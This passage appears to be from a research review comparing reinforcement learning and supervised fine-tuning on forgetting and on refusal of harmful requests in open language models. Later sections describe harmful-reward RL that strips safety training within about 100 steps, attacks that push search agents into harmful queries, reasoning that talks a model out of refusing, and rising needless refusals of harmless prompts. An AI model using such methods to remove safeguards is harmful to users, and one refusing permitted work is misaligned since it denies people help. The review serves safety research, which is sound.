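REINFORCE is the basic RL algorithm. With these rewards, it amounts to sampling answers from the current model and running SFT on the correct ones. SimPO, like DPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers. REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT, so negative examples made little difference, at least on this task. REINFORCE and GRPO, which both used the model's own answers, also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

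Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a proof that, when the reward is 1 or 0, policy-gradient RL converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting model. Closeness is measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. The proof treats each RL step as two operations. The first removes the wrong answers from the model's current distribution and rescales the correct ones so that their probabilities sum to one. The second fits the model to the resulting distribution.

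For example, suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and the starting model gives A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.1 and wrong answers the rest of the time. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling leaves A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, so the model is always correct but still prefers A by four to one. Now suppose that the example answers for SFT always say B, because whoever wrote them happened to prefer it. SFT then moves the model to B with probability 1. Both models get every answer right, but they lie at different distances from the start:

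$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,\pi_0) = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.69$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_0) = 1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.30$$

The extra distance comes entirely from the choice of labels. If the labels were A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, SFT would reach the same point as RL. These are the ideal labels from the experiment with digits.

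The theorem relies on the idealised assumptions that each step fits the rescaled distribution exactly, or with errors that shrink quickly, and that the set of models the network can represent has a convenient shape. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is not generally true of neural networks. In this example, ordinary gradient steps would not stop at 0.8 and 0.2, because the model samples A four times as often as B, so A gets more of the reinforcement and its share keeps growing. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* shows that RL with exact gradients keeps correct answers equally likely if they start that way, but A and B do not. The conclusion still holds, because even a model that always answered A would be only 0.92 from the starting model.

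A bigger problem is that the theorem and the forgetting law use opposite directions of KL divergence. The law uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which is infinite for both trained models in the example, because the starting model gives wrong answers half the time and the trained models never do. If each trained model kept 1% probability on wrong answers, and the SFT model also kept 1% on A, the values would be about 1.61 for RL and 3.20 for SFT. Both directions therefore show the SFT model moving further in this case, and they had similar R² values in the digits experiment. But a proof that RL minimises one direction doesn't show that it minimises the other, which best predicted forgetting.

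### The two-mode explanation

Chen and colleagues explain the same pattern with a simulation that represents a model's knowledge as a probability curve with several peaks, or modes, including one for what the model already knows and another for the new task. SFT minimises forward KL, and RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL. Forward KL is usually expected to spread probability over all the peaks and reverse KL to collapse onto one, which would mean that RL forgets more.

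It did so when the simulated model was a single bell curve, which started over the old peak and had to move to the new one. By the time the curve had gained 0.9 on the new task (where 1 is complete overlap), it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Both methods did badly because a single curve can't be centred on both peaks at once.

Then Chen and colleagues gave the model two bell curves, one already over the old peak and the other some distance from the new peak. At the same gain of 0.9, the model trained with forward KL had lost 0.12 of its old overlap. Forward KL first stretched the second curve towards the target, then drew probability away from the old curve. Reverse KL moved the second curve across and left the old curve almost intact. The researchers think this case is closer to practice because language models already have many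 modes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for a mixture of old and new parts in which only their weights can change. If the data contain only the new task, the forward-KL loss falls steadily as the weight on the old part falls, and is lowest when that weight is zero.

The simulation is useful for intuition, but it is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the forward-KL run needed a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse-KL run, because at the lower rate it failed to learn the new peak within 1,000 steps. The higher rate could therefore explain part of its forgetting. Second, the simulation has no prompts. Its old and new peaks are alternative outputs in a single distribution, whereas a language model's old abilities show up on different prompts, which neither SFT nor RL samples during training on the new task. Training on the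 new prompts presumably affects behaviour on the old ones through shared weights, and the simulation leaves out this connection.

RL also causes forgetting when the new task is far enough from anything the model already does. When Chen and colleagues moved the second curve's starting point from 4 to 6 units away from the new peak, reverse KL began to erode the old peak as well. This would matter for tasks on which the starting model almost never succeeds. In practice, a model learns little from such tasks through RL with a reward of 1 or 0, so it may often change too little to forget its old abilities.

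### On-policy data or the advantage estimate

A third study from 2025 reached the same result but explained it differently. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, on seven visual question-answering tasks one after another. Forgetting, measured as the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, was 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, the starting model scored 47.5%, the SFT model 30.6% and the GRPO model 48.3%. When they trained a text-only Qwen model on school mathematics and then on medical questions, forgetting was again 10.4 points under SFT and 1.8 under GRPO.

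Lai and colleagues ran each sequence once and used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL. The model also learned some tasks much better with SFT. On pathology images, its accuracy started at 21.8% and ended at 62.2% with SFT and 41.3% with GRPO. Some of the difference in forgetting may therefore reflect how much each model changed to learn the new tasks, although GRPO still ended with higher average accuracy, 60.0% against 54.0%.

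They attribute RL's lower forgetting to the advantage estimate, because GRPO leaves the weights unchanged when all the answers to a prompt get the same reward. SFT pushes the model towards the example answer even if the model has already mastered the prompt or cannot solve it. On this account, RL skips updates that would teach the model nothing but could still damage its other abilities.

The other two studies dispute this with evidence from REINFORCE, which they used without an advantage estimate. In the Chen experiments, the Llama 3.1 model lost 7.7 points elsewhere after REINFORCE training on instruction following, and improved slightly elsewhere after training on the other two tasks. The low forgetting after Countdown is not informative, because the model learned much less than with GRPO, gaining 7.5 points on the task against 60.4. On MMLU, though, it gained 8.6 points, not far short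 of SFT's 11.1, and lost nothing elsewhere, while SFT lost 38.5 points.

This rules out part of the explanation by Lai and colleagues. If every answer to a prompt is correct, REINFORCE still updates on all of them, so low forgetting does not depend on skipping prompts the model has already mastered. But REINFORCE makes no update if every answer is wrong, so the experiments leave open whether RL causes less forgetting partly because it skips prompts the model cannot solve.

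All three groups agree that the KL penalty is not the main cause. Shenfeld and colleagues left it out altogether. Chen and colleagues found little difference without it, except for Llama models on instruction following. Lai and colleagues got similar accuracy without it on their task sequence, but training became unstable and they had to restart several times from earlier checkpoints.

### Training on the model's own answers

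If on-policy data is what reduces forgetting, SFT should also cause less forgetting when it uses the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues tested this with progressively more on-policy versions of SFT. In the simplest, Self-SFT, they sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest for two epochs. This did not help much. After Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers. In another version, Iterative-SFT, the current model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. On two Qwen models, the resulting accuracy was about the same as with ordinary SFT or higher, with little or no forgetting.

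The failure of Self-SFT is hard to reconcile with the theory. Correct answers sampled from the starting model are, in expectation, the ideal labels of the digits experiment. In the example with A and B, 80% of them would be A and 20% would be B. SFT on such labels should beat RL, but in a language model it did far worse.

A likely reason is the number of possible answers. The small network chose among ten labels, while a language model can write a correct solution in many ways, and Self-SFT trained it on at most five for each prompt. Training on the same few answers twice pulls the model towards their exact wording as well as towards being correct. New samples in each round keep the model from settling on any one wording. If this is right, using fresh samples matters as much as where they come from, and a developer cannot approximate the theory's ideal labels with a handful of samples.

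Answer quality also affects forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which the latest checkpoint answers a small number of old prompts, and the high-scoring answers are added to the SFT data for the new task. The paper attributes the reduced forgetting to the on-policy data, but reports that replaying low-scoring answers was always worse than ordinary replay of the old examples.

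### Limits of the KL law

Chen and colleagues checked the forgetting law on their own runs and found that it held only loosely. GRPO had the smallest KL divergence and forgot the least. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence often forgot less. In the Llama-3.2-1B runs on MMLU, for example, Self-SFT lost 34.6 points with a KL divergence of 39.3, while ordinary SFT lost 28.9 points with a divergence of 48.4.

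The 0.52 is not directly comparable with the R² of 0.71, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve to their data. Pooling the tasks may also have weakened the correlation. For the same models, KL values reached 1,254.7 on Countdown but stayed below 50 on MMLU, although the losses were similar in size. The law might hold better within each task, but it would be much less useful for predicting forgetting in advance if every task needed its own curve.

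Two smaller studies also found exceptions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the correlation between how far a model moved and how much it forgot, for two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The correlation was moderately positive on one data set but often negative on a biomedical one, BioASQ, meaning that models that moved further tended to forget less. Each correlation rests on only six points. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), three methods moved a model almost equally far by another measure of distance between distributions, but caused different amounts of forgetting. The model kept about 83% of its earlier performance after an aggressive SFT run, 95% after a distillation run, and nearly all of it after RL. However, the RL run raised accuracy on school mathematics only from 44.8% to 47.2%,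 so little forgetting would be expected.

The distance a model moves therefore seems to be a good rough guide when runs differ a lot, as RL and badly behaved SFT do, but it is poor for choosing between two methods that move the model by similar amounts.

### Better-tuned supervised fine-tuning

A more basic objection is that the SFT runs in these studies were badly tuned. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated one of the worst cases for SFT, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. They saw the same heavy forgetting with their best reconstruction of the original settings, but when they used a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT gained more on MMLU than before, matched GRPO and lost essentially none of the earlier abilities. Both results are averages over three seeds.

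The smaller batches also meant more training steps at the low learning rate. Chen and colleagues trained on about 12,000 MMLU examples in batches of 128, which is fewer than 190 steps over two epochs. When they tried a lower learning rate, SFT failed to reach the target accuracy even after ten epochs, but that test used Self-SFT and varied only the learning rate and the number of epochs.

Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on tool use. Between two SFT runs, the gentler one scored 1.03 points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on the old ones. The new task's test set has only 97 examples, so 1.03 points is about one question. A developer choosing by new-task score would have picked the run that forgot heavily. The tests of old abilities covered nine areas, including jailbreaks and harmful requests, but the headline scores average over all nine.

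They also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method that needs example answers but no reward. The model writes its own answer to a prompt, then trains to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. This method tolerated a wider range of settings than SFT, but it also caused heavy forgetting when they tuned it only for the new task. When they tuned both methods for learning and retention together, SFT was competitive with self-distillation.

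This weakens the claim that on-policy training prevents forgetting. It applies less directly to the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared frontiers over many settings and so already included the successful SFT runs that forgot least. Still, they tried no SFT learning rate below $10^{-5}$, and lower rates might have narrowed the gap. Joshi and colleagues also chose their settings partly by testing old abilities, which works only if a developer knows in advance which abilities to check. A method that forgets little under most settings is safer for abilities that nobody thought to test.

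*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that low learning rates can reduce forgetting in SFT but take many more training steps, and so more computing time. It also found that mixing in pretraining data allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the damage to particular tokens. SFT data contain many tokens to which the model gives a very low probability while giving another token a high one, and the model's own answers contain hardly any. Leaving these tokens out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. Such tokens produce large gradients, which may be why a high learning rate does so much harm in SFT and why RL, which rarely trains on them, tolerates less careful settings.

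### Restoring lost reasoning with reinforcement learning

RL can also bring back an ability that SFT has weakened. Earlier work on running SFT before RL concluded that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Lambert describes an experiment from that work in which models were trained to follow street directions given as compass points, then tested on directions that used "left" and "right". The starting model got 80.8% of the steps right, compared with 91.8% after RL and 1.3% after SFT.

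Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, examined how models changed over the course of training. Their main task was a card game in which a model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. For the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, one solution is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of general ability, so a model should do well on the test only if it had learned arithmetic rather than memorised the training rule.

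In the standard SFT run of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then fell, while accuracy under the original rule kept rising. The loss on held-out examples with the original rule also kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected this drop. A Qwen model's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 120.

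Jin and colleagues then ran RL from SFT checkpoints at various stages. RL raised accuracy under the changed rule again and slightly lowered it under the original one, but accuracy under the changed rule never exceeded the peak that SFT had reached on its own at checkpoint 140. The earlier work compared only the final SFT and RL models, which makes RL look as if it had created a new ability. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL helps here because many hands have several solutions. SFT treats every solution except the one in the data as wrong, while RL rewards any equation that reaches 24.

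RL improved performance on the original game only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. In that range the model solved roughly 40 to 80% of the original problems, so RL had both successes and failures to learn from. Because the reward still concerned the original game, the recovery suggests that SFT had suppressed the ability rather than erased it. But RL also gave the model more arithmetic practice, so some of the improvement could be new learning.

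## Reinforcement learning runs that measured refusal

RL's advantage on general abilities may not extend to refusal. Knowledge and coding skill come largely from pretraining, whereas a model learns to refuse late in training and from a small part of its data. Chen and colleagues tested safety on two sets, but averaged the results with those from three other sets. When GRPO taught Qwen 2.5 7B general knowledge, the average loss was 0.2 points, or 1 point in total across the five sets, so the two safety scores could have fallen by more than 1 point combined only if other scores rose. When GRPO taught Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, the total loss was 17 points, so safety could have fallen much more.

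### Eight models compared with their starting points

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, measured harmful answers directly and concluded that RL with verifiable rewards maintains safety. They compared each of eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the model it was trained from. Six had gone through RL, of which three were public releases and three were trained by the researchers on mathematics. The two SFT models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, were public releases that had learned to reason through mathematics problems.

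The test had 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets: 1,000 from BeaverTails, 178 requests for hate speech, 100 about physical safety, 100 harmful questions from a data set on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 40 on polarising subjects such as immigration. Every answer began with "Let's think step by step". One classifier labelled each answer harmful or harmless, and another model scored it from 0 to 4. Neither method counts refusals, so the study measures the rate of harmful responses.

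Across the RL models, the rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1), while SFT raised it by 24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7). The 0-to-4 score barely moved under RL and rose by 0.83 under SFT. Changing the RL algorithm, the model size or the task (from mathematics to code) made little difference to the score.

The RL models are split in a way the average does not show. The table averages the published rates for the five sets, weighted by number of prompts, and adds accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

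| Starting model | Training | Harmful rate, before → after | MATH500, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% | 64.6% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8% → 51.0% | 63.6% → 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8% → 39.4% | 63.6% → 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | not given |
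| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% | 77.2% → 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% | 81.6% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% | 81.6% → 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% | 81.6% → 91.6% |

Both falls in the rate of harmful answers come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts before RL and so had little safety behaviour to lose. The run with the larger fall also ended with lower mathematics accuracy, so that model may have become worse at answering anything. (The paper is inconsistent about which model this run started from, so the table follows the paper's list of models.) The other four RL models gave slightly more harmful answers after RL. For the three that started from instruction-tuned models, the rise averaged 2.3 percentage points. In the 32-billion-parameter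 model, almost all of the rise came from BeaverTails, where the rate went from 9.9% to 15.7%, a difference of nearly four standard errors. RL did little damage in these runs, but the claim that it maintained or improved safety depends on models that had little safety behaviour to begin with.

SFT still did far more damage than RL from the same starting point (15 and 34 points against 4), but it also improved the models' mathematics much more. On MATH500, RL improved the 32-billion-weight model by 0.6 points, while SFT improved it by 11.6 and 10.0. On AIME24, a harder competition set, RL took it from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A run that teaches a model almost nothing will usually damage it little, and Cho and colleagues also stopped their RL runs early. The two RL models that did learn a lot of mathematics started from base models, so no mathematics run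 in the study shows RL teaching an aligned model a great deal while leaving its safety behaviour intact.

Besides mathematics, the two SFT models had learned to write out long reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can undo a refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family, complied more with harmful requests after training on mathematical reasoning. Its reasoning could start by noting that a request was harmful and still end in compliance. Some of the gap between RL and SFT may come from this style of reasoning and the data that taught it. The comparison cannot separate these effects from the effect of the training method.

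### How far safety can drift in theory

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect RL to preserve safety. They treat each answer to a prompt $x$ as following one of a finite number of paths $r$. Each path has a fixed probability $g_x(r)$ of being correct and a fixed probability $s_x(r)$ of being safe. RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ aims at the starting model's distribution reweighted by reward, as the first section explained, so here it multiplies each path's probability by $w_x(r) = \exp(g_x(r)/\beta)$ and rescales the total to one. The average safety of the trained model is then $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s_x w_x]/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w_x]$, where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the starting model's answers. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the change in safety is

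$$\mathbb{E}_{\star}[s_x]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s_x] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s_x, w_x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w_x]}$$

The paper presents the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the change, but its proof shows that the two are equal. If correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be safe, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful prompt 90% of the time and complies 10%. If both earn the same reward, the refusal rate stays at 90%. If complying earns 1 and refusing earns 0, then with $\beta = 1$ complying is weighted by $e \approx 2.72$, and the refusal rate falls to $0.9/(0.9+0.272)$, or 77%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 55%. The training details give a $\beta$ of 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds of complying by about 22,000.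 The KL penalty alone therefore gives almost no protection, and the argument depends on the reward being unrelated to safety.

The proof has a more serious gap for prompts outside the training data. It finds the ideal distribution for each prompt separately, as if the model could change its answers to one prompt without changing its answers to any other. The resulting formula describes what RL is aiming at on a mathematics problem in the training set, but the objective contains no reward or KL penalty for a harmful request, which never appears in that set. Applying the formula to that request, with equal rewards for all answers, gives zero drift only because it assumes that RL doesn't change the model's answers to prompts outside the training set, even though the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

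### Two nearly identical models that lost different amounts of refusal

An experiment by Lu and colleagues tests this assumption, although they designed it to find out whether two models that behave alike after SFT respond alike to further training. They started with a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion weights, taken after about 49 billion tokens, little more than 1% of its full pretraining. They continued pretraining six copies, each on 500 million tokens of a single kind: general web text, web text filtered in another way, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematical web pages, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

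All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse. Afterward, the copies scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%, averaged over AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

The researchers trained these two copies with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two integers between 1 and 1,000, such as 12 for 84 and 36. The training set had 4,000 problems, and the objective penalised KL divergence from the SFT model. Accuracy on 400 new problems rose from near zero to 59.4% for the web copy and 58.7% for the safety copy. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the safety copy's by 6.1. Given the starting rates above, the copies would then refuse roughly 73% and 82% of harmful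 requests, respectively.

A second RL task, the Countdown number puzzle, gave a similar result, as did the same comparison under DPO. The table shows refusal erosion in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Training after SFT | Web copy | Safety copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | GRPO, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | GRPO, Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | DPO, preferences scored by AI (UltraFeedback) | 32.2 | 24.0 |
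| OLMo-2-1B | DPO, votes by chatbot users (Chatbot Arena) | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | DPO, preferences scored by AI (UltraFeedback) | 25.3 | 10.5 |

On greatest common divisors, the gap between the copies was 10.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across seeds and a 95% interval of about 8 to 13 points. The Countdown gap was 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.4 and an interval from slightly below zero to 16, so that result is weak by itself. The three seeds varied SFT, the later training and testing, but not the extra pretraining, so a chance difference between two pretraining runs would show up under all three. The replication on Pythia-1B, an open model from another family, makes chance an unlikely explanation.

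RL with a verifiable reward can therefore erode refusal substantially, even when the task is harmless arithmetic and training includes a KL penalty. The same update reduces refusal by very different amounts in different models. After SFT, a developer could not have told from the usual tests which copy was more fragile.

The experiment can't show whether RL preserves refusal better than SFT, because Lu and colleagues did not use SFT to teach either RL task. The DPO results don't provide that comparison, since DPO taught something else. They also depend heavily on the data and the length of training. About 160 steps on user votes reduced refusal far less than 469 steps on AI-scored preferences.

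There are other reasons to expect more erosion here than in a typical chatbot. The starting models almost never solved the divisor problems, and in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL damaged old behaviour when the new task was very different from anything the model already did. The models were also very weak, scoring about 25% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among its four options. Finally, the refusal measure is based on stock phrases, and a model just trained on arithmetic might give a useless answer to a harmful request without using any of them. The researchers checked their phrase list against the WildGuard classifier, but only on answers from SFT and DPO checkpoints.

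### What protected the safety copy

Lu and colleagues used DPO to investigate why one copy held on to more refusal, and ran several controls:

- They applied the same SFT and DPO to the 49-billion-token checkpoint with no extra pretraining. This model lost 37.8 points, more than either copy, so extra pretraining on web text gave some protection and safety text gave more.
- They gave two models the same filtered web text and safety text in opposite orders. With the safety text last, DPO cost 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. With the safety text first, it cost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7.
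- They repeated the safety run with a single pass through the safety text, which has only 219 million unique tokens, and most of the protection remained.
- They removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. BeaverTails had 196 such prompts out of 1,000.

Protection also depended on the type of text. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so it is unlikely that the safety copy had just memorised refusals. Filtered web text and mathematics did not help. The synthetic educational text, which has no obvious connection with safety, gave partial protection, and after DPO the copy trained on it did not differ statistically significantly from the safety copy. The researchers suggest that critiques of harmful answers are harder to erode than surface phrasing, but the result for the educational text does not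 fit this explanation well.

The protection shrank as the final window became a smaller part of pretraining. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, a window of 500 million tokens is about 1% of the tokens before it, and it reduced erosion by 9.1 points. At 504 billion tokens, where the same window is about 0.1%, the reduction was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5, so it may have been zero. At the end of pretraining, after 4 trillion tokens, the reduction was about half a point. To test whether this decline came from the window's relative size or from how far pretraining had progressed, the researchers also shrank the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. A window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none. If relative size determines the effect, a developer would need around 40 billion tokens of safety text to get the same protection in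 the finished model as the 1% window gave.

The safety copy also refused more of the harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a test of needless refusal. In a separate comparison, DPO reduced its refusals on those prompts by 13.5 points less than it reduced the web copy's. The difference was about the same on XSTest's unsafe prompts (13.2 points) and much smaller on AdvBench (3.1). WildGuard classifier scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. So the safety copy kept a general tendency to refuse, which would lead it to decline more harmless requests from users. It also scored 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability, a gap that existed before DPO. On Pythia-1B, though, both copies refused about 38% of harmless prompts, so more needless refusal may not be inevitable.

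### Changes that a refusal rate can miss

RL can change which prompts a model refuses even if its overall refusal rate looks stable. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared an instruction-tuned model with models after GRPO-style reasoning training and found two changes that a test of only harmful requests would have missed. The refusal rate on harmless prompts in an ethics test rose from 0.52% to 15.77%. On questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, where declining is often right, the refusal rate fell from 24.52% to 16.66%.

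Models that use tools can also become less safe in their actions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) used RL to train Qwen and Llama models to search the web, with a reward unrelated to safety. When given harmful requests, the trained models mostly kept the refusals of their starting versions and ran harmless searches. But when an attack made them search, they produced a series of harmful queries, and their searches were less safe than the starting models' at all five query positions measured. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO, an older RL algorithm. A refusal rate computed only from text answers might therefore not show that a model's searches had become less safe.

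The training objective also affects harmful-response rates when RL starts from a base model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* found rates from 10.3% to 55.7% in OLMo 3 models trained this way, depending on what the reward covered, compared with 39.0% for the base model.

### When the reward favours harmful answers

RL removes refusal quickly if the reward is higher for harmful answers. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 100 RL steps overcame most of the safety training in the open models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion weights. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of StrongREJECT requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5.8% to 78.6%. SFT on the same harmful requests, with similar computing time, raised it to between 30.0% and 68.1%, depending on the learning rate. The RL step count is not comparable with the six SFT steps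 that removed refusal from Llama 2.

RL preserved general ability much better than SFT did. The Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K was 89.4% before training and 89.2% after RL. The two SFT runs that did the most damage to safety cut it to 33.2% and 49.4%. A gentler SFT run kept it at 87.6% but reached only 30.0% on StrongREJECT. As in the studies of general abilities, RL changed the behaviour it rewarded and left much of the rest in place. The consequences are worse here because the resulting model complies with harmful requests and is still competent.

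Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, found a similar loss when they trained the open OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b with a harmful reward through a commercial RL service. Its harmfulness score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.25 to 79.2 out of 100. The model also complied on a subject absent from its training requests. Its written reasoning also changed from refusing to complying, although the reward judged only the final answers.

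Both papers propose defences that use how RL learns. RL needs sampled answers that earn different rewards, so Feng and colleagues trained models to respond to harmful requests with very little variation, so that a harmful reward function would give the answers similar scores. In their tests, this cut the harmful-response rate after an attack by 52.4% on average. Huang and colleagues designed their defence for companies that run RL on a customer's behalf. The company mixes known harmful answers into the batch that the customer's reward function scores. If the function rates them above the model's own answers, the company turns the reward into a penalty. Both defences were tested by their designers, and outside testers have often found defences against harmful SFT to be weaker than first reported.

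### Why the results differ

The drift formula explains the harmful-reward results well. The training data contains harmful requests, and complying with them gets more reward than refusing, so reward and safety covary strongly on those prompts. A small KL penalty cannot preserve refusal under these conditions. This argument applies whether or not the reward is verifiable, since a program could easily check a reward that conflicts with safety. Cho and colleagues, however, treat verifiability as the key property.

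When the reward is for mathematics, the formula does not apply to refusal, because the training data contains no harmful requests. The change in refusal then depends on how much the mathematics updates disturb the weights that refusal uses, and the two copies of OLMo-2-1B show that this effect can vary almost threefold between models that pass the same tests. This dependence also helps explain why the Qwen2.5 models lost so little refusal. They had gone through full pretraining and much heavier instruction training, and the 32-billion-weight model had very little left to learn from the task. Either fact could account for the difference, and no experiment has separated them.

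The forgetting law of Shenfeld and colleagues has the same limitation, because staying close to the starting model on the new task's prompts does not guarantee staying close on harmful ones. Lu and colleagues have some evidence on this from a DPO check with one seed, in which the weights of the two copies moved almost exactly the same distance. On preference data kept out of training, an approximate KL measure was about 10% lower for the safety copy than for the web copy, while its loss of refusal was about 25% lower. The measure ranked the copies correctly but understated the gap, and a developer watching it would have had no reason to suspect that the web copy had lost a third of its refusals.

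Developers could close the gap by including harmful prompts in the RL objective so that it covers refusal, either by applying the KL penalty to those prompts or by rewarding the model for refusing them. A reward for refusing would train the model directly for safety. Developers would also need to include harmless prompts, since that reward could easily make the model refuse needlessly, as the safety copy did.

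Present evidence indicates that RL on harmless tasks does not always leave refusal intact. It is plausible that RL reduces refusal less than SFT does, but the evidence for this is mainly the comparison with OpenThinker and s1.1, where SFT had taught the models far more. Testing it would require training the same aligned model on the same task with each method, across a range of learning rates, and comparing refusal rates at equal accuracy.

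## Refusal across the released checkpoints of open models

Developers of open models often publish a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, and anyone can test these for refusal. The checkpoints come from full-scale training, so they show what happens to refusal in practice. Causes are harder to identify from them, because a developer usually changes the data, the objective and the length of training together from one stage to the next, and publishes only one run.

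### Twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3

The twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026) all share one base model. The developers made an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning first, and put each through SFT, DPO and RL in that order. They also trained five RL-Zero models by applying RL directly to the base model, with different data and objectives for each.

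Each checkpoint responded once to each of 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, two public safety tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers. SORRY-Bench's own judge also rated the answers to the SORRY-Bench requests.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, Claude judge | SORRY-Bench, own judge | AILuminate, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 55.4% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
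| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 24.9% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 34.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 46.3% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 34.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 18.1% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 37.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 47.3% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |
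| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 89.0% | 59.3% |

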